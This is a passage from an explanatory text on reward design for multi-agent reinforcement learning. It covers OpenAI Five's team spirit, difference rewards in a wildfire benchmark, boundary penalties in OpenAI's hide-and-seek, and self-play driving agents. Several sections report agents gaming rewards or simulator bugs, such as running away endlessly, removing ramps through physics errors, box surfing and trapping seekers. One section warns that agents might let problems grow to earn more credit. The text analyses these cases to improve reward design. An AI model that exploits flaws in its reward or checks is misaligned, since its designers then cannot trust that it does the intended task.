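OpenAI used a number called team spirit, τ, to set how much heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρᵢ and the average for its team is ρ̄, it receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Each hero keeps its own reward at τ = 0 and receives the average of all five heroes' rewards at τ = 1. The team's total reward is the same in both cases.

Suppose one hero earns 1 point and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.2, the first hero receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and each teammate receives 0.04. At τ = 0.97, the rewards are about 0.22 and 0.19.

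Sharing makes learning noisier, because each hero's reward also depends on what four others did. The last column gives a simple model's estimate of how much experience a hero needs, compared with no sharing, to detect how an action affects its own reward. The model assumes that the five heroes' own rewards, before sharing, vary independently and by the same amount.

| τ | Hero that earned 1 | Each teammate | Experience needed |
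|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1× |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.01× |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.1× |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.8× |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4× |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5× |

In this model, a little sharing does almost no harm, but full sharing does a lot. Without any sharing, though, a hero gets no credit for the gold a teammate collects with its help. OpenAI therefore kept τ low while heroes were learning to move and fight, and raised it later. In the 2018 list, τ rises from 0.2 to 0.97, and for OpenAI Five it eventually went from 0.3 to 1.

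Berner and colleagues tested different values of τ in small training runs. With τ = 0, the agent was fastest to reach the lowest skill ratings, below about 125 on their TrueSkill scale. With τ = 0.5, it was fastest to reach 150 and 175. This supports raising τ during training, but the test gives little evidence about the best value for strong players, because the version that beat OG was rated 254. They expected τ = 1 to be best later on because it matches the team's actual goal.

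OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and code, and raised τ only to 0.8. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so full sharing (τ = 1) was not necessary for play at that level. Rerun might have become stronger still with full sharing. OpenAI had planned to raise τ to 1 but ended the run first.

Raising τ also changes the balance between individual and team rewards. A hero's own death lowers its reward by 1 point at τ = 0 but only 0.2 at τ = 1, whereas a tower adds the same amount to every hero's reward at any τ. If nothing else mattered, a hero would accept up to two deaths for a 2.25-point tower without sharing, and up to eleven with full sharing. A designer who raises τ to encourage cooperation may therefore also make heroes sacrifice themselves more often, without changing any of the listed weights.

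Gershgorn (2018) reports in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that the heroes at first acted selfishly and stole kills from each other. As OpenAI raised τ, they began to fight together and save one another. In June 2018, OpenAI quoted the professional commentator Blitz as saying that the team felt like "five selfless players". These observations fit the purpose of team spirit, but the heroes were also training as τ rose, which may explain some of the change.

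*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tests the effect of who receives the shaped rewards in a simulated kitchen where one chef has to supply ingredients to another. The reward terms and their total stayed the same, but the intermediate rewards went either to both chefs or only to the one who acted. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the rewards. When only the acting chef received them, the return fell to 0.4 because the supplier largely stopped supplying ingredients. For one of the rewards tested, usable ingredient deliveries dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

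More sharing isn't always better, though. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) points to cases where groups with partly separate interests learned more productive behaviour than a single team with fully shared rewards. It also finds that learning the value of an action becomes harder as a team grows.

### Lane assignments

At one stage, OpenAI's heroes preferred to stay together in a single lane and fight any opponents they met there. This worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. To make the heroes try other arrangements, OpenAI randomly assigned each one to one or more lanes in every training game and penalised it for leaving those lanes before a randomly chosen time.

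The penalty for being in the wrong lane is −0.02 in the 2018 list and −0.15 per second in the later one. The two match if the 2018 penalty applies at each of the 7.5 steps per second. Before any scaling or sharing, an agent would lose 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, almost as much as the 10 points for winning.

Such a large penalty could badly distort play if it were permanent, but the network received each hero's lane assignment as an input, so it could learn to follow a restriction only when one applied. In evaluation games, OpenAI assigned every hero to all three lanes, which removed the restriction. AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies worked similarly, since the agent could also play without a target strategy.

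Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the random assignments and found that the assignments helped little. OpenAI may therefore not have needed the penalty, at least early in training, the only period the test covered. The heroes' crowding into one lane was a real problem, but other changes or more training might have solved it.

### A reward without the potential-based guarantee

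Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they state that its guarantees do not apply. Like a potential-based term, the 2018 version rewards increases in a score, but it differs in several ways that matter for the proof. A hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after it spends or loses the gold, and no deduction at the end of the game cancels the reward it has collected. The time scaling can also prevent gains and losses from cancelling. A hero that drops from full health to half at the start loses 0.56 points but gets only 0.34 back if it heals ten minutes later.

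The best policy for this reward may therefore not be the best policy for winning. While debugging, a team member happened to find that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of its games against the original, even though its shaped reward was about the same. Training maximised the shaped reward, so it was unlikely to find this improvement.

Strong play is also poor evidence that every reward term was well chosen. OpenAI's agents beat amateur teams while a bug gave them a large penalty for reaching level 25. Berner and colleagues set many details of the system without full ablations, so the separate effects of most weights, including the −0.6 for kills, remain unknown.

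Berner and colleagues also trained a five-hero team on wins and losses alone. It learned far more slowly than the shaped team but consistently beat a hand-coded opponent. It seemed weaker than the shaped team early in the game, though it learned to coordinate fights later on. This suggests that the shaping terms helped most with early play, which the time scaling was also meant to protect. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style too. Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and it had no good way to recover if the enemy avoided those fights. They did not trace this preference to a particular term.

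### Measuring each agent's contribution

Team spirit gives teammates a fixed share whether or not they contributed. A difference reward is a more principled solution, because it compares the team's score with the score it would have received had one agent not acted:

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here R is the team's score, s is the state and a is the actions of all agents. The second term keeps the other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, but replaces agent i's action with a default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing.

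Suppose three fire crews face three fires. One crew is enough to put out a fire, and the team earns 1 point for each fire put out. Crews A and B both go to the first fire, C goes to the second, and nobody goes to the third.

| Crew | Shared team reward | 1 point for working at a fire | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the difference reward shows the wasted effort. Without A, B would still have put out the first fire, so A receives nothing. If A goes to the third fire instead, the team's score rises from 2 to 3 and A's difference reward rises from 0 to 1. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains that any action that increases an agent's difference reward also increases the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on that agent's action.

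This comparison changes one agent at a time. If crews A and B both switch to the third fire, the first fire burns, the team still scores 2, and both again receive 0. Difference rewards make individual contributions clearer, but the agents still have to coordinate.

The difference reward's advantage over a shared reward grows with team size. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each of 100 agents a faulty measuring device. Each agent decided whether to include its device in a group, aiming to make the group's errors cancel out. Agents that received the shared score had difficulty learning, because 99 other decisions also affected it. A version of the difference reward that compares an agent's action with its average action worked best.

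### Evidence from simulated wildfires

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares these rewards with the learning algorithm held fixed. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a spreading fire on a 64 × 64 grid. To calculate an agent's difference reward, the program replays one step without that agent's firefighting and measures how much more would have burned.

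| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |

Moghaddasi trained eight teams of agents with each reward, using the same eight seeds, and the difference reward performed better in every paired comparison. The local reward was less effective because it also gave credit for duplicated work and for treatments that saved nothing. The difference reward kept its advantage when Moghaddasi made the simulation more realistic by requiring ground crews to carry water.

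Each replay used the same random events as the original step. In a test on an earlier version of the game, using different random events made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger. Nearly half of the values were negative, even though firefighting can never increase the burning in this simulation. If a designer replays a random game without controlling the chance events, the difference reward may reflect luck instead of the agent's contribution.

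A single-step comparison also has a weakness when actions have delayed effects. If a fire would burn 1 cell now and 3 more on the next step, a crew that puts it out immediately gets a difference reward of 1. A crew that waits a step before putting it out gets 3, even though one cell has burned. This happens because the subtracted score depends on the current state, which the crew made worse by waiting. Replaying the whole game without the crew would avoid this, because both choices would be compared with the same outcome. The one-step version still worked well in Moghaddasi's experiment, but a designer should check that agents don't let problems grow to earn more for solving them.

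### The cost of the comparison

Difference rewards require a known formula for the team's score or a simulator that can return to an earlier state. One-step replays for a five-player team add five simulations at every step. Replaying to the end of the game takes much more computation. A Dota 2 game has about 20,000 steps, so a replay from a random step lasts 10,000 on average. Doing this for all five heroes at every step would take a billion simulated steps, as many as 50,000 ordinary games, while team spirit only requires averaging the five heroes' rewards.

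A trained network can estimate the missing outcomes with less computation. Foerster and colleagues trained one to predict the team's return, then compared the prediction for an agent's action with the average prediction over the actions it could have taken. In StarCraft battles, this outperformed the other methods of its type that they tested. But in the wildfire game, Moghaddasi found that the same approach did no better than a shared reward. The networks predicted the team's return accurately but overestimated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. One agent's effect is a small difference between two large predictions, so a small error in either prediction can be larger than the effect itself.

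In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), Castellini, Devlin and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the reward for a single step. This is easier because the correct answer doesn't change as the agents' policies improve. Their method outperformed several alternatives, particularly with larger teams, but like one-step comparisons, it is weak when actions have delayed effects.

Difference rewards can also fail when a task needs several agents at once. If three crews must work together to put out a fire and only one has arrived, removing that crew wouldn't change the team's score, so it gets no reward for staying. Moghaddasi describes a method called D++ that addresses this by adding imaginary copies of the agent and measuring how the team's score would change.

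For a small team, the shared reward is still worth trying first. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites work in which PPO with only a team reward matched more elaborate credit-assignment methods on StarCraft benchmarks. Difference rewards become more attractive as teams grow and agents duplicate each other's work, provided the simulator can replay a step with little computation.

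## Boundary penalties that keep agents inside the intended game

Even teammates that share rewards well may win in a way that defeats the purpose of the game. For instance, in hide-and-seek on an open plain, a hider can stay out of sight by running away forever. If running away is the best policy, potential-based shaping can't prevent it, so the designer has to penalize leaving the play area or change the arena.

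Baker and colleagues faced this problem in their hide-and-seek project at OpenAI, and fined agents 10 points for leaving the play area.

### The game and its six stages

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents can move, turn, grab an object and lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees anything within a 135-degree cone in front of it unless something blocks the view.

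A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody receives a reward, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each of the other 144 steps, the hiders receive a team reward of +1 for staying hidden or −1 for being seen, and the seekers receive the opposite. A hider's total from this reward therefore lies between −144 and +144. An agent that strays outside an 18-metre square also receives −10. No reward depends on touching a box or a ramp.

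In self-play, the agents went through six stages. Baker and colleagues give the number of episodes (games) for the first five. The number for the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
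| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | 458 million |

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But a seeker could still drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This works because an agent's movement force acts on its body whether or not it is on the ground, and any box it is grabbing moves with it. Locking every box only partly solved the problem for the hiders. Their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all.

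Later work supports the early part of this sequence. *SRL* (2023), which describes a large-scale training system, lists four stages, ending with locked ramps. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) also found four stages, in a smaller arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a hider and a seeker that saw the arena through generated first-person images developed strategies similar to the main milestones of the 2019 project, though they learned in a very different way.

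### Why Baker and colleagues penalised leaving

OpenAI writes in its summary of the project that the penalty confines the agents "to a reasonable space". Without it, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly, according to the news site Packt Hub. Baker and colleagues add that these hiders used the boxes as shields.

Running away endlessly makes sense for a hider under the game reward. A hider that leaves at once has a 96-step lead, and the box it carries blocks the view from behind, so it doesn't need a shelter. The seekers learn little from chasing a hider they can't catch, so the autocurriculum could stall at the first stage. Baker and colleagues do not report how many runs ended this way, but even a rare failure wastes a lot of computation when a run takes hundreds of millions of episodes.

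A smaller arena also makes tools easier to discover. *AutoDIME* (2022), which trained agents in a slightly modified version of the game, points out that agents first learn to use a ramp by happening to move it in a helpful way. This happens less often in a larger arena, since doubling the length of each side quadruples the area in which a randomly wandering agent has to come across the ramp.

### How much the penalty costs an agent

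A hider gains 2 points per step by being hidden instead of seen, so a penalty of 10 cancels the gain from five steps of hiding. Whether this is enough to keep agents inside depends on how often the penalty applies. The description by Baker and colleagues could mean a single penalty for leaving or a penalty for every step outside, and the second would be a much stronger deterrent.

Suppose a hider has 100 steps left. If it stays in the play area, the seekers will see it for the rest of the game. If it leaves, its team will stay hidden.

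| Choice | Reward over the last 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Stay and be seen | −100 |
| Leave, with a single charge | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Leave, with a charge at every step | 100 − 1000 = −900 |

A single penalty would hardly discourage endless running, because leaving would increase the team's total reward as soon as it kept the team hidden for more than five extra steps. A penalty at every step is therefore the more likely reading, and it is also simpler to program. According to OpenAI's guide to the project's code, rewards belong in wrappers, which are layers of code around the basic simulation. A wrapper that penalizes agents at every step only has to check their positions, whereas one that penalizes them once must also keep track of which agents it has already penalized.

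The preparation phase is another reason to apply the penalty at every step. Baker and colleagues state that all agents receive zero reward during that phase. If this includes the penalty, a hider could leave the play area in the first 96 steps and avoid a one-time penalty, but a repeated penalty would still apply from step 97.

Even a repeated penalty may not stop an agent from leaving the play area. If one step outside keeps a hider's team hidden for six steps when it would otherwise have been seen, the hider gains 12 points and loses 10. Each teammate also gains 12 points, and loses none if the penalty applies only to the agent that leaves. At the extreme, one step outside could turn 144 steps of being seen into 144 steps of being hidden, a gain of 288. A penalty of more than 288 would remove the incentive for even that step, but such large and rare losses would make the return much harder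 for the value function to predict.

The penalty also makes the game slightly general-sum, because when a hider loses 10 points for leaving, no seeker gains them. This probably matters little once agents have learned to stay inside, because the penalty then rarely applies. Crediting the 10 points to the other team would remove the imbalance, but it would also reward seekers for pushing hiders out of bounds, as in Sumo.

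### Moving and removing a boundary penalty

Baker and colleagues did not report how the six stages change without the penalty, but they did test a boundary penalty in a related food-protection game. Three hiders protect 50 food pellets in the middle of a walled arena from two seekers. Each pellet the seekers collect gives every seeker 3 points and takes 3 from every hider. The game lasts 200 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 100, while the hiders prepare, and the hiders can't move for the last 60. To keep the hiders near the food, Baker and colleagues penalized them 1 point for going too close to the wall after the preparation phase.

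Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers then tried one version of the game without the penalty and another with the penalty throughout.

| When hiders pay for being near the wall | Training samples before they trap the seekers | Difference in behaviour |
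|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stays in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | The hiders stay outside the trap |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box |

No version of the penalty prevented the unexpected strategy. The original applied only after the preparation phase, when most of the pushing was over. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders found a way to reach the corner without going there themselves. Penalizing an agent's position doesn't limit what the agent can do from permitted positions.

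Learning took twice as long with the original penalty and four times as long with the penalty throughout, probably because a hider that avoids the wall seldom discovers how to use a corner. These figures may not apply to the −10 penalty in the main game, which keeps agents away from an area where they have nothing useful to learn. But they show that a boundary drawn too tightly can slow learning even when the agents end up with nearly the same strategy.

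### Exploits that the penalty did not stop

The −10 penalty stopped hiders from running away forever, but agents found other flaws in the simulator. Packt Hub lists two that involve ramps. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

A hider can remove a ramp from the arena without crossing the boundary itself, and this keeps seekers from using the ramp just as locking it would. A penalty based only on agents' positions doesn't discourage this. In a simpler version of the game, with one fixed room in a corner of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside. Hiders couldn't lock ramps in this version, so they had a particularly strong reason to remove them. They learned to pull the ramp into their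 room before blocking the doors.

Box surfing is harder to classify. Baker and colleagues count it as the fifth stage, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting when it happened. But their paper lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid, along with running away behind boxes and exploiting errors in the physics. They could probably have prevented it by letting agents propel themselves only while touching the ground. However, the sixth stage is a response to surfing, so without surfing the agents would probably have stopped at four stages.

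Whether a designer should remove such a flaw depends on the purpose of the training. Box surfing was valuable to researchers studying how long competition would keep producing new strategies, but it would be useless for training real robots, which can't drag along a box they are standing on.

### Walls, early endings, penalties and repairs

A solid wall is the most direct way to confine agents. Unlike a penalty, it has no weight to tune, and agents can't cross it even when leaving would earn them more reward. But agents can use walls in their strategies. Hiders in the main game built shelters against walls, and hiders in the food-protection game needed the corner for their trap. Agents' sensors also detect the wall, so a policy trained with one may not work as well in an open field.

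Agents can also pass through simulated walls. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) describes seekers that did this at high speed in a version of the game with flying agents. This can happen because simulators move objects in small jumps. An agent travelling at 20 metres per second in a simulator with 50 updates per second moves 40 centimetres between updates, which can be enough to skip a thin wall. Thicker walls, a speed limit or more frequent updates would help.

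The designer can also end the game when an agent leaves, as Bansal and colleagues did when their goalkeeper left its area. This saves computing time and prevents the agent from benefiting by staying outside. But in a game with a reward at every step, it may give a losing agent a reason to leave. A hider in plain view with 100 steps left expects to lose another 100 points. If leaving ends the game and carries a penalty of 10, the hider loses 90 fewer points by leaving. To remove this incentive, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the most the agent could still lose, which is 144 at the start of the scored phase.

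The size of the penalty would matter less if leaving counted as a forfeit. The team that left would receive −1 for every remaining step and the other team +1, so leaving would never be better than staying. But opponents would then have a reason to push agents out. Ending games early would also give all agents less practice, since untrained agents that wander at random may end most games before any of them has touched a box.

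Designers also have to be careful with constant rewards when agents can end a game early. Adding 1 to every agent's reward at every step doesn't change the best policy in a game that always lasts 240 steps, because it raises every possible return by the same amount. If agents can end the game, the same change encourages them to prolong it, as the wrestlers' standing bonus does, and subtracting 1 encourages them to finish sooner.

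Penalizing agents without ending the episode early lets them correct their mistakes and keep practising. It also suits places where a wall would be unnatural, such as the edge of a road in a driving simulator. However, agents can still cross the boundary despite the penalty, avoid the penalty in a way the designer overlooked, or become too cautious. In the game with flying agents, a large penalty for colliding with seekers led some hiders to move into the corners of the arena and stay still.

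Designers can also record boundary crossings separately from the reward. Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks for testing safe learning methods, does this in a task where an agent circles a point without crossing a boundary. The learning algorithm can then seek the highest reward that keeps the total for crossings below a limit. The designer has to decide how much time outside is acceptable, which is often easier than deciding how many steps of hiding that time is worth. The algorithm still has to enforce the limit, and an agent may break it during training.

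When an exploit depends on faulty physics, the best remedy is to repair the simulator. A penalty for launching off ramps would have to be defined so that it doesn't also punish ordinary ramp use, whereas a repair prevents the launch without changing the reward. But designers often discover the flaw only after long training. By then, agents may have built later strategies on it, and the designer may have to redo some of the training.

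For a simulated arena with a natural edge, a thick wall is usually the better first choice, because the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty would keep agents from crossing. A penalty makes more sense in open terrain, or if the trained agents will later work without a wall. In either case, the designer should record how long agents and objects spend outside, because the total reward can look normal even while hiders are moving ramps out of the arena.

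### How much competition achieved by itself

Baker and colleagues attribute the strategies solely to the autocurriculum that competition creates. This is accurate as far as the reward goes, since nothing in it favours using boxes or ramps. The boundary penalty only discourages leaving the arena, and an agent can avoid it without touching a tool. But the designers also chose the arena, and their own experiments show how much that choice affected the strategies.

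| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

The game reward is the same in every row, yet the number of stages ranges from two to six. With random walls, agents reached all six stages even when each team had one player and the boxes never varied. Without walls, single hiders with random starting positions learned to run away, using boxes as movable shields. This resembles the endless running that the boundary penalty was meant to stop, but hiders can also do it inside the arena. Walls probably helped because a hider needs fewer boxes to build a shelter when a wall already forms one side.

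Competition gave the agents a reason to use tools, but to learn how, they also needed a suitable arena, a suitable training method and a great deal of computing power. Each update of the standard network used a batch of 64,000 short sequences of play, and agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the fourth stage. Baker and colleagues also gave the value function the full state of the arena during training, including everything hidden from the agents. When they restricted it to what the agents could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing got no further than using ramps.

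In a further experiment, Baker and colleagues placed food in the middle of the arena and let hiders earn points by eating it, but only while the whole team was hidden. This condition kept the food from becoming an alternative to hiding. The small extra reward redirected the strategy that competition had produced, and hiders learned to build their forts around the food. In a harder version, each piece disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so a fort had to enclose the whole square to be fully useful. Hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples when the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth. When they were a quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

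### Competition compared with rewards for exploration

Baker and colleagues also compared competition with exploration bonuses, which reward agents for unfamiliar experiences instead of success in a game. One method gives an agent a reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited its current state. The reward falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth, which encourages the agent to seek new states.

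The results depended heavily on what the state included. When it included only box positions, agents learned to navigate and moved boxes a lot. When Baker and colleagues added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents observe, the agents moved boxes far less. A second method, random network distillation, rewards an agent for reaching states where one network poorly predicts the output of a second, fixed network. It did only slightly better than counting states with the full set of observations.

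Describing the box in more detail probably makes novelty too easy to find. The counting method divides each measurement into 30 ranges. Two coordinates for a box give 900 combinations, so the agent soon has to move the box to see a new one. Adding a rotation and two velocities raises the total to about 24 million, and the agent can find new combinations with tiny movements. The designer therefore has to choose which measurements to include, which is a form of shaping even though the bonus isn't tied to a particular goal.

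OpenAI describes the behaviour produced by rewarding novelty as seemingly undirected, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built recognisable shelters. This is good evidence that competition gives behaviour a purpose that novelty alone does not. It is weaker evidence for Baker and colleagues' claim that competition needs less human guidance. They didn't have to choose which measurements to count, but they had to invent a game in which boxes and ramps were useful. They also didn't combine the two approaches, so a small exploration bonus might still have helped competing agents discover ramps sooner.

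The skills also transferred less well than the shelters might suggest. Baker and colleagues retrained agents on five other tasks, such as counting hidden objects and placing boxes on marked spots. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of the tasks than agents trained with exploration bonuses or from scratch, but they were worse at counting objects than the agents trained with exploration bonuses. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never played hide-and-seek, though they eventually did as well.

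*Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* instead rewarded some of the desired skills directly. Hiders received 0.001 for every frame they stayed hidden, and a reward for each door or window they blocked. Seekers received 0.001 for every frame in which they saw a hider, and 1 for crashing into one. The hiders also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty. They began to build shelters after about 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million episodes, or 6 billion steps, for OpenAI. The paper gives OpenAI's figure as 25 million steps, which greatly understates the difference.

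The reward for blocking doors can't be the only cause of this. In a comparison over 3.3 million steps, hiders that trained without the easier levels only learned to run away. The flying agents also played a different game, which had no ramps and had openings that a single object could close. When the seekers trained against hiders that could build shelters, the seekers' reward fell sharply and they found no new way in. They may not have trained long enough, since OpenAI's seekers needed another 75 million episodes to counter the first shelters.

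Designers can reward a skill directly only if they can name it in advance. Baker and colleagues could have rewarded hiders for blocking doors, and would probably have seen shelters much sooner. But they did not know that their simulator allowed seekers to surf on boxes, so they could not have written a reward for it.

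## Reward terms for conduct that winning does not require

In hide-and-seek, it was enough for the agents to stay inside the arena, because their behavior there affected nobody else. An agent trained to drive may have to share the road with people, who expect it to keep to one side, stop at stop signs and let pedestrians cross. Driving is also not a zero-sum game, since all drivers share the goal of arriving without a crash. The agents can therefore all earn a high reward by following conventions that would be useless or dangerous among people.

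### Why self-play misses human conventions

Suppose two cars approach each other on an unmarked road. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they crash and each loses 1. Keeping right and keeping left are both equilibria, and the reward favours neither, so chance early in training decides which one the agents learn. If they settle on the left, they earn the maximum in self-play, but an agent will crash when it meets a person who drives on the right.

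This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum result against any opponent. In driving, a strategy that works perfectly when every driver uses it can be disastrous when other drivers use different ones.

Stopping at a stop sign when the junction is empty delays the discounted reward for arriving, so if the reward covers only arrivals and collisions, an agent will learn not to stop. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, write that agents rewarded only for arriving safely may also learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

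The two problems need different reward terms. Driving on the right is already an equilibrium, so a potential-based term could steer agents towards it, as Devlin and Kudenko steered theirs towards matching actions. Stopping at an empty junction isn't part of any equilibrium, so designers need a term that changes the game's equilibria, such as Bansal and colleagues' bonuses for defending that looks realistic.

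### Fair racing in Gran Turismo

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI trained to play Gran Turismo Sport. A race rewards speed, but stewards penalise drivers who cause collisions, and it is hard to write a formula for who is to blame.

The designers started with a penalty for any contact, whoever caused it. On the fast Sarthe circuit this didn't prevent enough collisions, and raising the penalty made the agent too timid to race well. They instead added a penalty for contact that was probably the agent's fault. It applied when the agent hit an opponent from behind or from the side on a straight, or collided in a bend without being hit from behind. They also added a penalty for running into the back of another car, which grew with the difference in speed.

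This let the agent drive close to its opponents without a much larger penalty for being near them. The designers also rewarded it for gaining ground on a nearby opponent and penalized it for losing ground, so it couldn't collect extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking.

In July 2021, a team of Sophy agents lost to four top human drivers by 86 points to 70. In October, an improved version won 104–52. The designers had changed several parts of the training in between, so the scores don't show how much the penalties contributed.

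### Gigaflow's reward

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained agents to drive in ordinary traffic rather than races. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one network controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians travelling between random points on a city map. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight GPUs, without using recordings of human driving.

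| Event or behaviour | Reward | Range of the weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision at a speed of v metres per second | −(α + 0.1v) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −α | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −α | 0 to 1 |
| Uncomfortable acceleration or jerk | −α for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Facing along the lane | Up to about −α per second for facing the wrong way, and more at speed | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
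| Keeping to the centre of the lane | Depends on the distance from the centre | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second | Fixed |
| Reversing | −α per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second | Fixed |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues describe it as nine individually tuned terms. It is short for a system that drives so well, but it covers lane direction, lane position and red lights, so the agents didn't have to discover those conventions through self-play. They did discover others that no term covers, such as the zipper merge, in which cars from two lanes take turns entering one.

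### A different temperament for each driver

At the start of each episode, every driver gets its own random weights from the ranges in the table. The network takes these weights as inputs, so it can learn a different driving style for each combination. A driver with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point for a crash at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains at one waypoint. With a weight of 3, it loses 4 points. Some drivers are cautious, others often run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

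Drivers can't see each other's weights or goals, so they have to be ready for both careful and reckless neighbours. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues made this harder by having up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason. The network didn't train on these drivers' experience, but the other drivers still had to cope with them.

The designer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining, much as OpenAI could lift its lane restrictions in Dota 2. Several newer driving simulators have adopted random weights as inputs, including *Pictura* (2026) and the one that Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. *SHRED* (2026) also gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards.

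### Why the red lights were short

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training because discounting makes agents less likely to wait. With their discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a ten-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by 3.3%, and a one-minute wait reduces it by 18%.

A driver that expects to earn another 2 points on its route and has a red-light weight of 0.2 should stop if the wait is ten seconds, because waiting lowers its expected return by only about 0.07 points. It should run the light if the wait is a minute, because the loss rises to 0.36, which is more than 0.2. With short lights, a driver with a substantial red-light weight never gains by running one. The trained agents also waited at longer lights in later tests. Their network has no memory, so it can't keep track of how long it has been waiting and run the light after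 a long wait.

The small time penalty applies only while a driver is moving, because an ordinary penalty for every second would have given drivers another reason not to wait.

### How well Gigaflow's drivers did

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained network on benchmarks that were not used in its training. In CARLA, a driving simulator with hand-designed hazards, it averaged 94.7 out of 100 across three sets of routes, compared with 88.3 for the best earlier system. On nuPlan, based on recorded traffic, it scored 93.8, against a previous best of 92.2. In Gigaflow itself, when all the agents were set to drive cautiously, they averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, about 17.5 years of continuous driving.

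The last figure is evidence of how well the agents drive among copies of themselves, which is what self-play trains. The benchmarks are a better test of driving among drivers they did not train with, but they differ in which rules they enforce. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan leaves red lights out of its score, so a high nuPlan score can't show that a driver obeys them.

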